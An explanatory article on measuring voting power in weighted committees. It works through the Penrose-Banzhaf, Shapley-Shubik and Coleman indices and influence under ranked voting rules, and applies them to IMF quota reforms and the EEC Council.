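# Measuring Voting Power in Weighted Committees: Influence Indices, Simulation and the IMF's Quota Reforms

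## Weighted voting, vote shares and the IMF's quota reviews

In weighted voting, some members cast more votes than others. Shareholders' meetings work this way, as do several international organisations, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty. A *weighted committee* consists of a set of members with different numbers of votes, a set of options, and a voting rule that turns the members' preferences into one choice. A member's *vote share* is its votes as a percentage of all votes. This share does not generally measure the member's influence on the outcome, and examples with very small committees are enough to show that 10 percent of the votes need not mean 10 percent of the influence.

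Suppose three members hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes, and a proposal passes if it gets more than half. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, because the two large members have 98 percent together and either of them has 51 percent with the small one. All three therefore have equal influence, as if each had one vote, although the small member has about a twenty-fifth as many votes as either of the others.

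If the vote shares change from 49, 49 and 2 percent to 40, 35 and 25 percent, the smallest member gains 23 points but no member's influence changes, because any two members still win and no one wins alone. If the shares change instead to 51, 47 and 2 percent, only two points move, but the first member now decides everything. If the shares stay at 49, 49 and 2 percent but a decision requires 60 percent, the two large members must agree with each other, and the small member's vote never matters.

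That last situation has occurred in a real institution. From 1958 to 1972 the Council of the European Economic Community (EEC), in which the governments of the six member states took decisions, had these weights:

| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| France | 4 |
| West Germany | 4 |
| Italy | 4 |
| Belgium | 2 |
| Netherlands | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 1 |
| Total | 17 |

When the Council voted by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, the proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg had one vote, which could change the result only if the other members in favour had exactly 11. That was impossible because every other member had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had no influence under this rule, even though it had 5.9 percent of the votes and only about 0.2 percent of the Community's people.

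Luxembourg could affect the outcome under other treaty rules. When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, the 12 votes had to come from at least four members, and Luxembourg could be the fourth alongside France, West Germany and Italy. It could also block any decision that required unanimity. The weights alone therefore do not determine a member's voting power. Measuring that power requires knowing when the member is *decisive*, meaning that a change in its vote would change the outcome. This depends on how all the members' votes add up against the requirement for passing.

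### How the IMF makes up its votes

The word "quota" has two meanings. Voting theorists use it for the number or share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. At the IMF, it is the financial commitment that every member has to make, as the Congressional Research Service defines it. From here on, *IMF quota* means the financial commitment and *threshold* means the share of votes needed to pass a decision. The IMF also uses "voting power" to mean a member's vote share, whereas voting theorists mostly use it to mean influence.

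According to the IMF's (2026) *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*, a member's quota determines how much it must pay into the Fund, guides how much it can borrow, and fixes its share of any new special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the Fund issues and also uses as its unit of account. Quotas and "basic votes" together determine how many votes each member has.

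Under the Articles of Agreement, the Fund's founding treaty, basic votes make up 5.502 percent of all votes, and the members share them equally. Each member also has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes. The quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes.

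The same number can be calculated from total quotas, which come to about SDR 476.4 billion, or 4.764 million votes. These are 94.498 percent of all votes, so the total must be about 5.041 million. Dividing the remaining 5.502 percent equally among 191 members gives 1,452 votes each.

In general, if member $i$ has quota $q_i$, all quotas sum to $Q$, and there are $n$ members, then the vote share is

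$$s_i = 0.94498 \cdot \frac{q_i}{Q} + \frac{0.05502}{n}.$$

With 191 members, the second term gives each member about 0.029 percent of all votes. That is about a third of Ethiopia's votes but almost none of the United States' votes. Because the United States' quota votes also count for slightly less than their full proportion, its 17.42 percent of quotas becomes 16.49 percent of votes.

### Two boards and three thresholds

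The Board of Governors and the Executive Board both use these votes. The Board of Governors is the highest decision-making body and holds all the Fund's powers, but it may delegate most of them to the Executive Board, which runs the Fund's day-to-day business. According to the IMF, each member country appoints one governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head, and the governors normally meet once a year.

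The Executive Board has 25 directors. A few represent a single large member, such as the United States, while the others each represent a group of countries. Ethiopia is in a group of 17 African countries whose director, by Yaregal's figures, has 70,549 votes, or 1.40 percent of the total. A director must cast all of these votes the same way, even if the countries in the group disagree. For measuring influence, the Fund is therefore two weighted committees, one with 191 members and one with 25. A country has the same number of votes of its own in both, but its influence may differ, because a country in a group can affect the Executive Board's decisions only by affecting how its director votes.

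Most decisions need more than 50 percent of the votes cast. Some financial decisions, such as setting the rate of charge on the Fund's loans, need 70 percent of all votes, and a few more important decisions, including any change in quotas, need 85 percent. The United States can block a decision that needs 85 percent by itself, because all other members together have 83.51 percent. The effect of the 85 percent threshold on the other members' influence is much less obvious and has to be calculated.

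### The reviews: 14th, 16th and 17th

The Articles require the Board of Governors to review quotas at least every five years. A review can raise the total, which gives the Fund more money to lend, and it can change members' shares of the total, which changes their shares of the vote.

The 14th review, agreed by governments in 2010, doubled total quotas. According to the Reuters reporters Lawder and Shalal, it also raised the shares of China, Brazil and India and reduced those of mainly European countries. The US Congress approved it only in December 2015, as part of a budget deal, and it came into force on 26 January 2016. This reform makes the IMF a useful test case because one can compare the change in each member's vote share with the change in its influence. The 15th review ended in 2020 without a quota increase.

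Under the 16th review, the Board of Governors adopted a 50 percent increase in every member's quota on 15 December 2023, which would take total quotas to about SDR 715.7 billion. It also adopted a cut in the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), credit lines that some members provide to the Fund. The increase takes effect only when members with at least 85 percent of quotas have consented in writing and lenders with 90 percent of the NAB have agreed to the cut. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reports that, as of 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented and 59 had not.

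The United States, which has about 17.4 percent of quotas, was not among the 132. Consent from all of the other 58 would have brought the total to only about 82.6 percent, short of the required 85 percent, so the increase cannot happen without US consent. Adding US consent alone would have raised the total to about 90.2 percent.

The United States needs an act of Congress to consent to its quota increase. Lawder and Shalal reported in April 2026 that the increase was missing from the fiscal 2026 appropriations law (enacted on 3 February, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026)), although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his predecessor had supported it. Some Republicans objected that the deal favoured China because it came with a commitment to revise quota shares later. The administration requested the increase in its fiscal 2027 budget. In June, the Arkansas congressman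 French Hill (2026) proposed adding it to a defence bill. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* would let the United States consent to an increase of SDR 41,497.1 million, half its present quota, provided that Congress also passed the appropriation.

The Executive Board had already moved the deadline for consents to 15 May 2026, and on 8 May it extended the period another six months, to 15 November, as the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records. A month before the November deadline, Bessent told the Fund's annual meetings that the United States was still working to secure approval, according to Newsroom America's summary, *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). If consents fall short at a deadline, the Board can extend the period again by a simple majority of the votes cast. The outcome of the 16th review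 hardly affects the division of votes, as the formula above shows.

The 17th review may matter much more. In April 2026 the Executive Board took up the Diriyah Guiding Principles, eight general statements meant to bring members closer together before they negotiate. The principles are named after the April 2025 declaration that called for them. Under them, each review should make quota shares "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy", protect the shares of the poorest members and avoid excessive change for any one member. Members have also agreed to work on a replacement for the 2008 quota formula.

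These aims are in tension, and the principles contain no numbers. The last of the eight is that all members should implement completed reviews in a timely manner. The Bretton Woods Project (2026), an organisation that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, noted that the principles were endorsed when the largest shareholder had not yet ratified the previous review. In his October statement, Bessent did accept that any realignment should follow members' relative position in the world economy, under a new formula.

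### Why an equal rise leaves influence where it was

If every quota rises by half, no member's vote share changes. In the formula for the vote share, $q_i$ and $Q$ grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and the second term does not contain quotas. Ethiopia would have about 4,510 votes from its quota and 2,178 basic votes, or some 6,690 of a total of 7.56 million, which is 0.088 percent, the same share as now. The thresholds are also percentages, so the same combinations of members could pass a decision as before. Any measure of influence that depends only on the rules and the vote shares therefore gives the same result before and after the increase.

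A 50 percent rise in every member's quota leaves vote shares unchanged because basic votes grow in proportion to total votes. Until 2011, each member had a fixed 250 basic votes, so every general quota increase reduced basic votes as a share of the total, at the expense of the smallest members. If basic votes were now fixed at 1,452 per member, the same rise would lower Ethiopia's share of the vote from 0.088 to about 0.080 percent.

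The second condition is that every member takes up the increase. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela were unable to consent as of the October 2025 count. If the increase took effect without them, their shares of total quotas would fall by about a third, and all other members' shares would rise very slightly.

By contrast, a realignment that shifts one percentage point of total quotas from one member to another also shifts 0.945 points of vote share. The effect on influence depends on where the thresholds lie. As with the three-member committees, a shift in shares can leave members' ability to pass or block a decision unchanged, or alter it drastically. The United States, for example, can veto decisions that need 85 percent of the votes. If it lost one point of quota share, its vote share would drop to about 15.5 percent and it would keep the veto. If its quota share fell from 17.42 to below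 about 15.84 percent, it would lose the veto because the other members could reach 85 percent without it.

### Judging the rules without knowing the preferences

The members' preferences are deliberately left out of these examples. *A priori influence* is how much a member's preferences affect decisions, judged only from the rules and the vote shares, not from actual preferences or alliances. The opposite approach starts from how the members actually behave: who usually sides with whom, who drafts the proposals, and who can threaten or persuade.

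A member's influence can depend entirely on how the others vote, even when the rule and vote shares stay the same. In the earlier committee with 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes, the small member never affects a decision if the two large members agree on everything, but settles every vote if they always disagree. An a priori analysis assumes neither pattern and considers all the ways the three might vote.

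One reason to leave known alliances and opinions out of a measure of voting power is that voting rules outlast the politics of the day. The ministers who agreed the 14th review in 2010 were setting vote shares for disputes nobody could yet foresee, and an alliance that looked permanent then might have dissolved by the time the reform came into force. Another reason is fairness. If votes were allocated by actual influence, a country that was often in the minority would have a claim to extra votes as compensation for its opinions, and would lose them when its opinions changed.

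There is also a more practical reason to hold assumptions about preferences fixed when studying a reform. Suppose China's success in IMF decisions rose after 2016. The new vote shares could have caused the rise, or other governments might have moved closer to China's views. Changing only the votes in the analysis isolates the reform's effect.

The simplest a priori calculations are unrealistic because they treat a coalition of the United States and Iran as no less likely than one of France and Germany. This seems a fatal objection if the aim is to forecast next month's vote. It is a much weaker objection to a claim about the voting rules, because such a claim is meant to leave out countries' current alignments.

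But leaving out preferences is not entirely neutral. Some a priori results need no assumption about preferences. Luxembourg's vote could not change a qualified-majority decision on a Commission proposal whatever the six governments wanted, and the United States can block an 85 percent decision whatever the other 190 members want. Most questions, though, are about degree, such as how much more influence Japan has than Ethiopia. Answering them requires assumptions about how likely each pattern of votes is, and there is more than one way to assign those probabilities when nothing is known about preferences.

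## Measuring influence when there are two options

In a *weighted voting game*, a committee votes yes or no on one proposal at a time. Member $i$ has $w_i$ votes, and a proposal passes if the members in favour have at least a threshold of $t$ votes. A coalition is the set of members who vote yes, whether or not they are allied. It is a *winning coalition* if it has enough votes to pass a proposal, and a losing one otherwise. For any set of members $S$, $v(S)=1$ if $S$ wins and $v(S)=0$ if it loses.

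Suppose $S$ is the set of members other than $i$ who vote yes. Member $i$ is decisive if $S$ loses alone but wins once $i$ joins, so that $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = 1$. This happens when the others' yes votes fall short of $t$ by no more than $w_i$. Member $i$ is then decisive however it votes, because the proposal passes if it votes yes and fails if it votes no.

Consider a committee whose members A, B and C have 6, 5 and 3 votes. There are 14 votes in all, so a simple majority is 8. The three members can vote in eight ways:

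| A (6) | B (5) | C (3) | Yes votes | Result | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 14 | passes | none |
| yes | yes | no | 11 | passes | A, B |
| yes | no | yes | 9 | passes | A, C |
| no | yes | yes | 8 | passes | B, C |
| yes | no | no | 6 | fails | B, C |
| no | yes | no | 5 | fails | A, C |
| no | no | yes | 3 | fails | A, B |
| no | no | no | 0 | fails | none |

Each member is decisive in four of the eight patterns. When all three agree, nobody is decisive, because two votes are enough to win. When they split two to one, either member of the majority could reverse the result by switching sides, but the third member could not.

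### The Penrose-Banzhaf index

The simplest way to turn this count into a measure is to treat all patterns as equally likely. That amounts to *impartial culture*, the assumption that members' preferences are independent and that each member is as likely to be for a proposal as against it. The *Penrose-Banzhaf index* is the probability that a member is decisive under this assumption. The other $n-1$ members can vote in $2^{n-1}$ ways, so

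$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all members. In the 6-5-3 committee, B and C can vote in four ways, and A is decisive in the two where they disagree. Its index is 1/2, and so are those of B and C.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who had studied mathematics, published the idea in 1946. With the new United Nations in mind, he wanted to know how much voting power each country should have in a world assembly. *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the field, reports that his work was soon forgotten (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004). John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of it in 1965. The US Supreme Court had just required electoral districts to give every citizen's vote about the same worth, and weighted voting looked like a way to comply.

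Banzhaf originally counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the result, and said he assumed nothing about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption he had no reason to count them all equally. Three years later, in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf (1968) assumed that all combinations are equally likely a priori, and defined a person's voting power as the fraction of them in which that person could change the outcome. (The number in the title is his estimate of a New Yorker's voting power in presidential elections relative to that of a citizen in another part of the country.) He expected critics to complain that the measure depends on a small number of close votes, and replied that engineers measure the strength of a rope at its breaking point.

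### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had taken a different route in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, which appeared in 1954. Imagine that the members join the yes side one at a time, in random order. At some point the yes votes reach the threshold, and the member who brings them there is *pivotal*. The *Shapley-Shubik index* is the share of all $n!$ orders in which a member is pivotal. If the $s$ members of the set $S$ come before $i$, they can arrive in $s!$ orders, and the members after $i$ in $(n-s-1)!$ orders, which gives

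$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

In the 6-5-3 committee, no member reaches 8 votes alone, but any two members do together, so the second to join is always pivotal. Each member comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3.

The random order came from game theory, where Shapley had worked out what a player can expect to gain from a game in which the winners share a fixed prize. The index applies his formula to voting. Felsenthal and Machover call this notion P-power, for "prize", as opposed to I-power, for influence over whether proposals pass. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman criticized the prize interpretation, arguing that most committees decide whether to do something and that the winners cannot divide the consequences among themselves; a new law, for example, also applies to the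 people who voted against it.

Coleman's objection seems right for most of what the IMF's boards do. When the Executive Board approves a loan, the directors who voted yes do not split it. But the objection is to the assumption that voters are dividing a prize, and one can derive the same formula without that assumption.

### Two assumptions about how votes arise

Suppose that every proposal has some general appeal $p$, a number between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely, and that each member votes yes with probability $p$. Once $p$ is fixed, the members vote independently. The probability that exactly the set $S$ of the other members votes yes is then

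$$\int_0^1 p^{s} (1-p)^{n-1-s}\, dp = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!},$$

which is the weight of $S$ in the Shapley-Shubik formula. So this index, too, is a probability of being decisive. Straffin proved this in 1977, according to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), together with a companion result: if every member has its own $p_i$, drawn separately, the probability of being decisive is the Penrose-Banzhaf index. The separate $p_i$ average out to one half, and the members are back to tossing fair coins.

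With a common $p$, every number of yes voters from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. In the 6-5-3 committee, zero, one, two and three yes voters each have probability 1/4. Each of the two unanimous patterns therefore has probability 1/4, and each of the six split patterns has probability 1/12. A is decisive in four of the split patterns, so its probability of being decisive is 4/12, or 1/3, as before. In *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2020) call this assumption *impartial anonymous culture* and present the two indices as the same probability under two distributions of preferences.

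Both indices can also be derived from a roll call, in which members vote yes or no in turn until one member's vote settles the result, whatever the remaining members do. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) states that if the order is random, a member's chance of casting that vote is its Shapley-Shubik index, whatever the probability of a yes vote, as long as it is the same for everyone. If the member always votes last and the others decide by tossing fair coins, its chance is the Penrose-Banzhaf index.

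Felsenthal and Machover accept that the Shapley-Shubik index can measure influence in this way, but deny that it is then truly a priori, because it treats members as "identical clones". A common $p$ does make votes correlated, so any two members vote alike two thirds of the time, compared with half the time under independence. A committee's rules imply neither that much agreement nor that members who read the same staff papers will vote independently. Both assumptions treat all members alike and treat yes and no alike. Independence is simpler, but it is still a substantive assumption about how members vote.

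The choice can matter a great deal when one member is much larger than the rest. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, considers a member with 20 percent of the votes while many small members share the remainder equally, with a threshold of 50 percent. If there are 100 small members, the large one is decisive whenever between 38 and 62 of them vote yes. If each small member votes by tossing a fair coin, this happens about 99 percent of the time, because their votes usually split almost evenly. If every number of yes votes is equally likely, it happens in 25 cases out of 101, or just under 25 percent.

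### What normalising gains and loses

The Shapley-Shubik values of all members add up to one, since every order has exactly one pivotal member. Penrose-Banzhaf values generally do not. In the 6-5-3 committee they add up to 3/2, because six of the eight patterns have two decisive members at once and the other two have none. Dividing each value by the total gives the *normalised index*:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\psi_i}{\sum_{j \in N} \psi_j}.$$

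Each member then has 1/3 of the influence, which is easy to compare with vote shares because they also add up to one. A has 43 percent of the votes, B 36 and C 21, so C has the most influence relative to its votes.

The drawback is that the normalised index is no longer a probability. Suppose the committee raises its threshold from 8 votes to 12, so that all three members must agree. Each member is now decisive only when both others vote yes, and its Penrose-Banzhaf index falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The normalised index and the Shapley-Shubik index both stay at 1/3, so neither shows that every member has become decisive half as often.

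A member's probability of being decisive and its share of the total can move in opposite directions. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of a committee in which three members have one vote each, a fourth has none, and a proposal needs three votes. Each of the three voting members has a Penrose-Banzhaf index of 1/4 and a normalised index of 1/3. If the fourth member also gets a vote and the threshold stays at three, each original voter's Penrose-Banzhaf index rises to 3/8, because it is now decisive whenever exactly two of the other three vote yes. But its normalised index falls to 1/4, because four members now share the total equally.

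Felsenthal and Machover themselves once got this point wrong. In one of their examples, members have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes and the threshold is 11. If the largest member takes over the vote of a one-vote member, its normalised index falls from 11/23 (47.8 percent) to 17/36 (47.2 percent). They reasoned that nobody loses power by acquiring votes, so in 1995 they rejected the normalised index as a measure of relative power. By 1998 they had changed their minds. The largest member's probability of being decisive rises from 33/64 to 34/64. Its share falls because each of the four remaining one-vote members becomes decisive in 2/64 of cases instead of 1/64.

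A country's normalised index can fall after an IMF reform even if its votes matter as often as before. Checking whether they matter less often requires the unnormalised values.

### Coleman's three measures

Being decisive can mean being able to stop a proposal that would pass or to rescue one that would fail. These may be very different abilities, and Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, a paper that appeared in a book in 1971, measured them separately. Let $\omega$ be the number of winning coalitions among the $2^n$ possible patterns, and $\eta_i$ the number of ways the others can vote that make member $i$ decisive. Coleman's measures are then

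$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{2^n}, \qquad P_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\omega}, \qquad I_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2^n - \omega}.$$

The body's *power to act*, $\alpha$, is the probability that a proposal passes when all patterns are equally likely. A member's *power to prevent action*, $P_i$, is the probability that it could have stopped a proposal, given that the proposal passed. Its *power to initiate action*, $I_i$, is the probability that it could have carried a proposal, given that the proposal failed. For the 6-5-3 committee, with values in the order A, B, C, three thresholds give these results:

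| Votes needed | Power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Penrose-Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 9 | 3/8 | 1, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 12 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 9 votes gives A a veto, because B and C together have only 8. By changing its vote, A could then stop every proposal that passes, but could reverse only three of the five that fail. At a threshold of 12, everyone has a veto and almost nothing passes.

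The three measures are tied to the Penrose-Banzhaf index by

$$\psi_i = 2\alpha P_i = 2(1-\alpha) I_i,$$

which also makes $\psi_i$ the harmonic mean of $P_i$ and $I_i$. Many writers concluded that Coleman had merely restated Banzhaf. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting*, argues that they were misled by normalising. Dividing either $P_i$ or $I_i$ by its total produces exactly the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index, so anyone who always normalises will never see a difference. Before normalisation, the two measures are equal only if half of all patterns pass, as under a simple majority.

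Leech's main example of a gap between the power to block proposals, $P_i$, and the power to get them passed, $I_i$, is the United States in the IMF. For any member with a veto, $P_i = 1$ and $I_i = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. If a high threshold makes $\alpha$ very small, such a member can block every proposal but has almost no chance of turning a failed proposal into a successful one.

Coleman's approach also covers thresholds below half of the votes. Game theorists usually exclude these because two opposing groups could both win, and Leech calls the exclusion a bad habit. A fire alarm is an example of such a low threshold, since anyone in the building can set it off. With three people in the building, the power to act is 7/8, each person's power to initiate is 1, and each person's power to prevent is 1/7. Under the unanimity rule, the values for initiating and preventing are swapped.

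Coleman applied his measures to the United Nations Security Council and concluded that its rules had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlargement made matters slightly worse. The original Council had 11 members, five of them permanent, and needed seven votes to pass a resolution. If all five permanent members had to vote yes, a resolution passed in 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of yes and no votes, or 2.8 percent. After enlargement to 15 members, with nine votes needed, the same condition gives 848 of 32,768, or 2.6 percent.

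### Influence and success

A government may care more about getting the result it wants than about being decisive. *Success* is the probability that the outcome matches the member's vote, whether or not that vote made the difference. Penrose first defined a member's power in terms of success, in 1946, as the amount by which its chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. This is half the Penrose-Banzhaf index, which he reached in 1952 by doubling his measure.

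To see why, split all votes into those where member $i$ is decisive and those where it is not. If it is decisive, the outcome always goes its way. If it is not, the others have already settled the outcome, and $i$, whose vote is an independent fair coin, agrees with them half the time. Therefore

$$\text{success}_i = \psi_i \cdot 1 + (1-\psi_i) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\psi_i}{2}.$$

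Each member of the 6-5-3 committee has a success rate of 3/4 under simple majority. A, for example, votes with the outcome in six of the eight patterns in the table. Luxembourg could never change the outcome of a vote in the EEC Council, but it would still have been on the winning side half the time.

In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry reached the same identity by proposing that success is the sum of luck and decisiveness. With independent votes, luck is 1/2 and decisiveness is $\psi_i/2$. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Barry's paper, which dismissed Banzhaf's index as a "gimmick", had reinvented Penrose's measure.

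The derivation fails if members' votes are correlated, because a member that is not decisive may still agree with the result more than half the time. Under the common-$p$ assumption, A in the 6-5-3 committee fails to get its way only when B and C both vote against it. This can happen in two ways, each with probability 1/12, so A's success rate is 5/6. The identity would give 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3, which is too low because A agrees with the result three-quarters of the time when it is not decisive, rather than half.

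Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, compared the two assumptions for simple majority voting among $N$ equal members. If votes are independent, success approaches 1/2 as the committee grows. With a common $p$ and an odd $N$, it is

$$\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{4N}.$$

In a committee of 101, a member who votes independently is decisive about 8 percent of the time and successful 54 percent of the time. With a common $p$, it is decisive 1 percent of the time but successful 75 percent of the time. Kirsch notes that, among distributions that treat yes and no symmetrically, the identity holds only for independent votes. A government's record of getting its way is therefore weak evidence of influence if its views tend to match everyone else's.

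### Abstention, graded votes and several candidates

So far we have assumed that members vote yes or no, but real committees usually let them abstain. Suppose the 6-5-3 committee decides by a majority of the votes cast, and B abstains. If A votes yes and C votes no, the proposal passes by 6 to 3, as it would have if B had voted yes. If A votes no and C votes yes, it fails by 3 to 6, as it would have if B had voted no. Abstention therefore can't always be counted as a yes or always as a no. At the IMF, abstaining has the same effect as voting no in decisions whose threshold is a percentage of all votes, but not in those whose threshold is a percentage of votes cast.

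Felsenthal and Machover found that writers on voting power had long overlooked abstention, and that almost all had misstated the Security Council's rule as a result. A resolution needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member against, so it could pass with all five permanent members abstaining. The 2.6 percent calculated above assumes that all five must vote yes, so it understates how easily the Council can act.

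Felsenthal and Machover developed indices for votes with abstention in 1997. Other theorists went further with $(j,k)$ games, in which each member chooses one of $j$ levels of approval and the rule combines these choices into one of $k$ levels of outcome. An ordinary yes-or-no vote is a $(2,2)$ game, and a vote with abstention is usually a $(3,2)$ game.

Such graded votes still require the options to have a natural order, from less approval to more. Candidates for a job or sites for a headquarters have no such order. Edward Bolger began extending the Penrose-Banzhaf index to elections with several candidates in 1983, and in 1986 he studied power indices for *multicandidate voting games*, in which each member votes for one of $r$ candidates. The members of the 6-5-3 committee may no longer be equal in such a game, because if each backs a different candidate and the most votes win, A's candidate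 is elected. But a multicandidate game uses only each member's vote for a single candidate. A rule that compares candidates in pairs, or gives points for second place, also depends on how each member ranks the other candidates.

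## Measuring influence when members rank three or more options

A committee that chooses among three candidates, as the IMF's Executive Board may do when it elects the Fund's Managing Director, needs a rule for turning the members' rankings into a winner. If every member ranks all $m$ options without ties, there are $m!$ possible rankings. With options a, b and c, the six rankings are abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba, where bca means b comes first, c second and a last. A *preference profile* lists every member's ranking, so three members and three options give $6^3 = 216$ profiles.

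In *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz and colleagues extended the Penrose-Banzhaf index from two options to any number and compared five voting rules. With more than two options, a member's influence depends on the voting rule as well as on the votes.

### Five voting rules

Under each rule, a member with six votes counts as six voters with identical rankings. Ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet.

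- *Plurality*: each member gives all its votes to its favourite, and the option with the most votes wins.
- *Plurality with runoff*: an option with more than half of the votes wins at once. Otherwise the two leading options go to a second vote.
- *Instant runoff*: if no option has more than half of the votes, the one with the fewest drops out, and its votes pass to the highest remaining option in those members' rankings. This continues until an option has more than half.
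- *Borda*: an option gets $m-1$ points for each vote that ranks it first, $m-2$ for each that ranks it second, and so on down to zero. The highest total wins.
- *Copeland*: the committee compares every pair of options by majority vote, and the option that wins the most comparisons is chosen. An option that beats all the others, known as a *Condorcet winner*, therefore always wins.

The two runoff rules give the same result if there are only three options or only three members. In general, though, all five can disagree, as in this example by Kurz and colleagues with four members and five options:

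| Member | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | c b a e d |
| 2 | 4 | d a b e c |
| 3 | 3 | e b a d c |
| 4 | 2 | a e d b c |

Under plurality, c wins with 5 of the 14 votes. If the rule required a runoff when no option has a majority, c would face d and lose by 9 to 5, because everyone except member 1 ranks c last. Under instant runoff, b is eliminated first and a second, and a's 2 votes pass to e. Now c and e have 5 votes each and d has 4, so d is eliminated, its votes pass to e, and e beats c by 9 to 5. Under Borda, a wins with 36 points, two more than b. Under Copeland, b wins because it beats every other option in a pairwise vote, although no member ranks it first.

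Member 1 would prefer plurality here, but it might prefer another rule if preferences were different. An a priori comparison of the rules therefore has to cover all possible preference profiles.

### One changed ranking at a time

Start by drawing a profile at random under impartial culture, so that all $(m!)^n$ profiles are equally likely. Then pick a member $i$ and replace its ranking with one of the other $m!-1$ rankings, also at random, while leaving everyone else's ranking as it was. If the winner changes, member $i$ has a *swing*. The probability of a swing is

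$$\hat I_i = \frac{1}{(m!)^n\,(m!-1)} \sum_{P} \sum_{P_i' \neq P_i} \Delta(P; P_i'),$$

where $P$ runs over all profiles, $P_i$ is the member's ranking in $P$, and $P_i'$ is its new ranking. $\Delta$ is 1 if the winner changes and 0 if it does not. When there are two options, the only possible change is from yes to no or from no to yes, and the formula gives the Penrose-Banzhaf index.

A member might change its ranking because it has learned something about a candidate, traded favours, sold its vote or made a mistake. Kurz and colleagues count every change that alters the winner, whatever the reason, whereas studies of manipulation count only the changes that benefit the member. One could also allow only small changes, such as swapping two neighbouring options. In an earlier version of their paper, they say that this restriction would not affect their qualitative conclusions about the IMF.

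Even a dictator, whose favourite always wins, does not have a swing every time. If the dictator's ranking is abc and changes to acb, a still wins. The other four possible changes put b or c first and so alter the winner. With three options, a dictator's probability of a swing is therefore 4/5. In general, $(m-1)!-1$ of the $m!-1$ possible changes keep the same favourite, which leaves a probability of

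$$\frac{m!-(m-1)!}{m!-1}.$$

This probability is 18/23 for four options and 96/119 for five. The *influence index* $I_i$ is $\hat I_i$ divided by this probability, so it is always one for a dictator and zero for a member whose ranking never affects the outcome.

An index of 0.5 means that the outcome is on average half as sensitive to the member's ranking as it would be if the member had all the votes. With three options, a random change to the member's ranking then has a 40 percent chance of altering the winner. An index of 0.5 does not mean that the member's favourite wins half the time, because a favourite can win even when the member has no influence.

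### The 6-5-3 committee under Borda

Members with 6, 5 and 3 votes have equal influence when they decide between two options by simple majority. Suppose they now choose among three options by Borda, and their rankings are bca, abc and cba. Option b gets $6 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 1 = 20$ points, c gets 12 and a gets 10, so b wins. The following table gives the points for a, b and c, and then the winner, after each possible change by one member:

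| New ranking | Member 1 changes | Member 2 changes | Member 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 22, 14, 6: a | (its present ranking) | 16, 20, 6: b |
| acb | 22, 8, 12: a | 10, 15, 17: c | 16, 17, 9: b |
| bac | 16, 20, 6: b | 5, 25, 12: b | 13, 23, 6: b |
| bca | (its present ranking) | 0, 25, 17: b | 10, 23, 9: b |
| cab | 16, 8, 18: c | 5, 15, 22: c | 13, 17, 12: b |
| cba | 10, 14, 18: c | 0, 20, 22: c | (its present ranking) |

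Four of member 1's five changes alter the winner, compared with three of member 2's and none of member 3's. Over all 216 profiles, the three members have 588, 516 and 312 swings. A dictator would have $216 \cdot 4 = 864$, and dividing by this number gives influences of 0.681, 0.597 and 0.361. Member 1 has almost twice as much influence as member 3, a difference that an index for two options would not show at all.

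For the other rules, Kurz and colleagues found these values, in the order of members 1, 2 and 3:

| Rule | Three options | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.667, 0.444, 0.444 | 0.750, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.800, 0.320, 0.320 |
| Either runoff | 0.556, 0.556, 0.500 | 0.583, 0.583, 0.500 | 0.600, 0.600, 0.500 |
| Borda | 0.681, 0.597, 0.361 | 0.737, 0.625, 0.364 | 0.763, 0.646, 0.384 |
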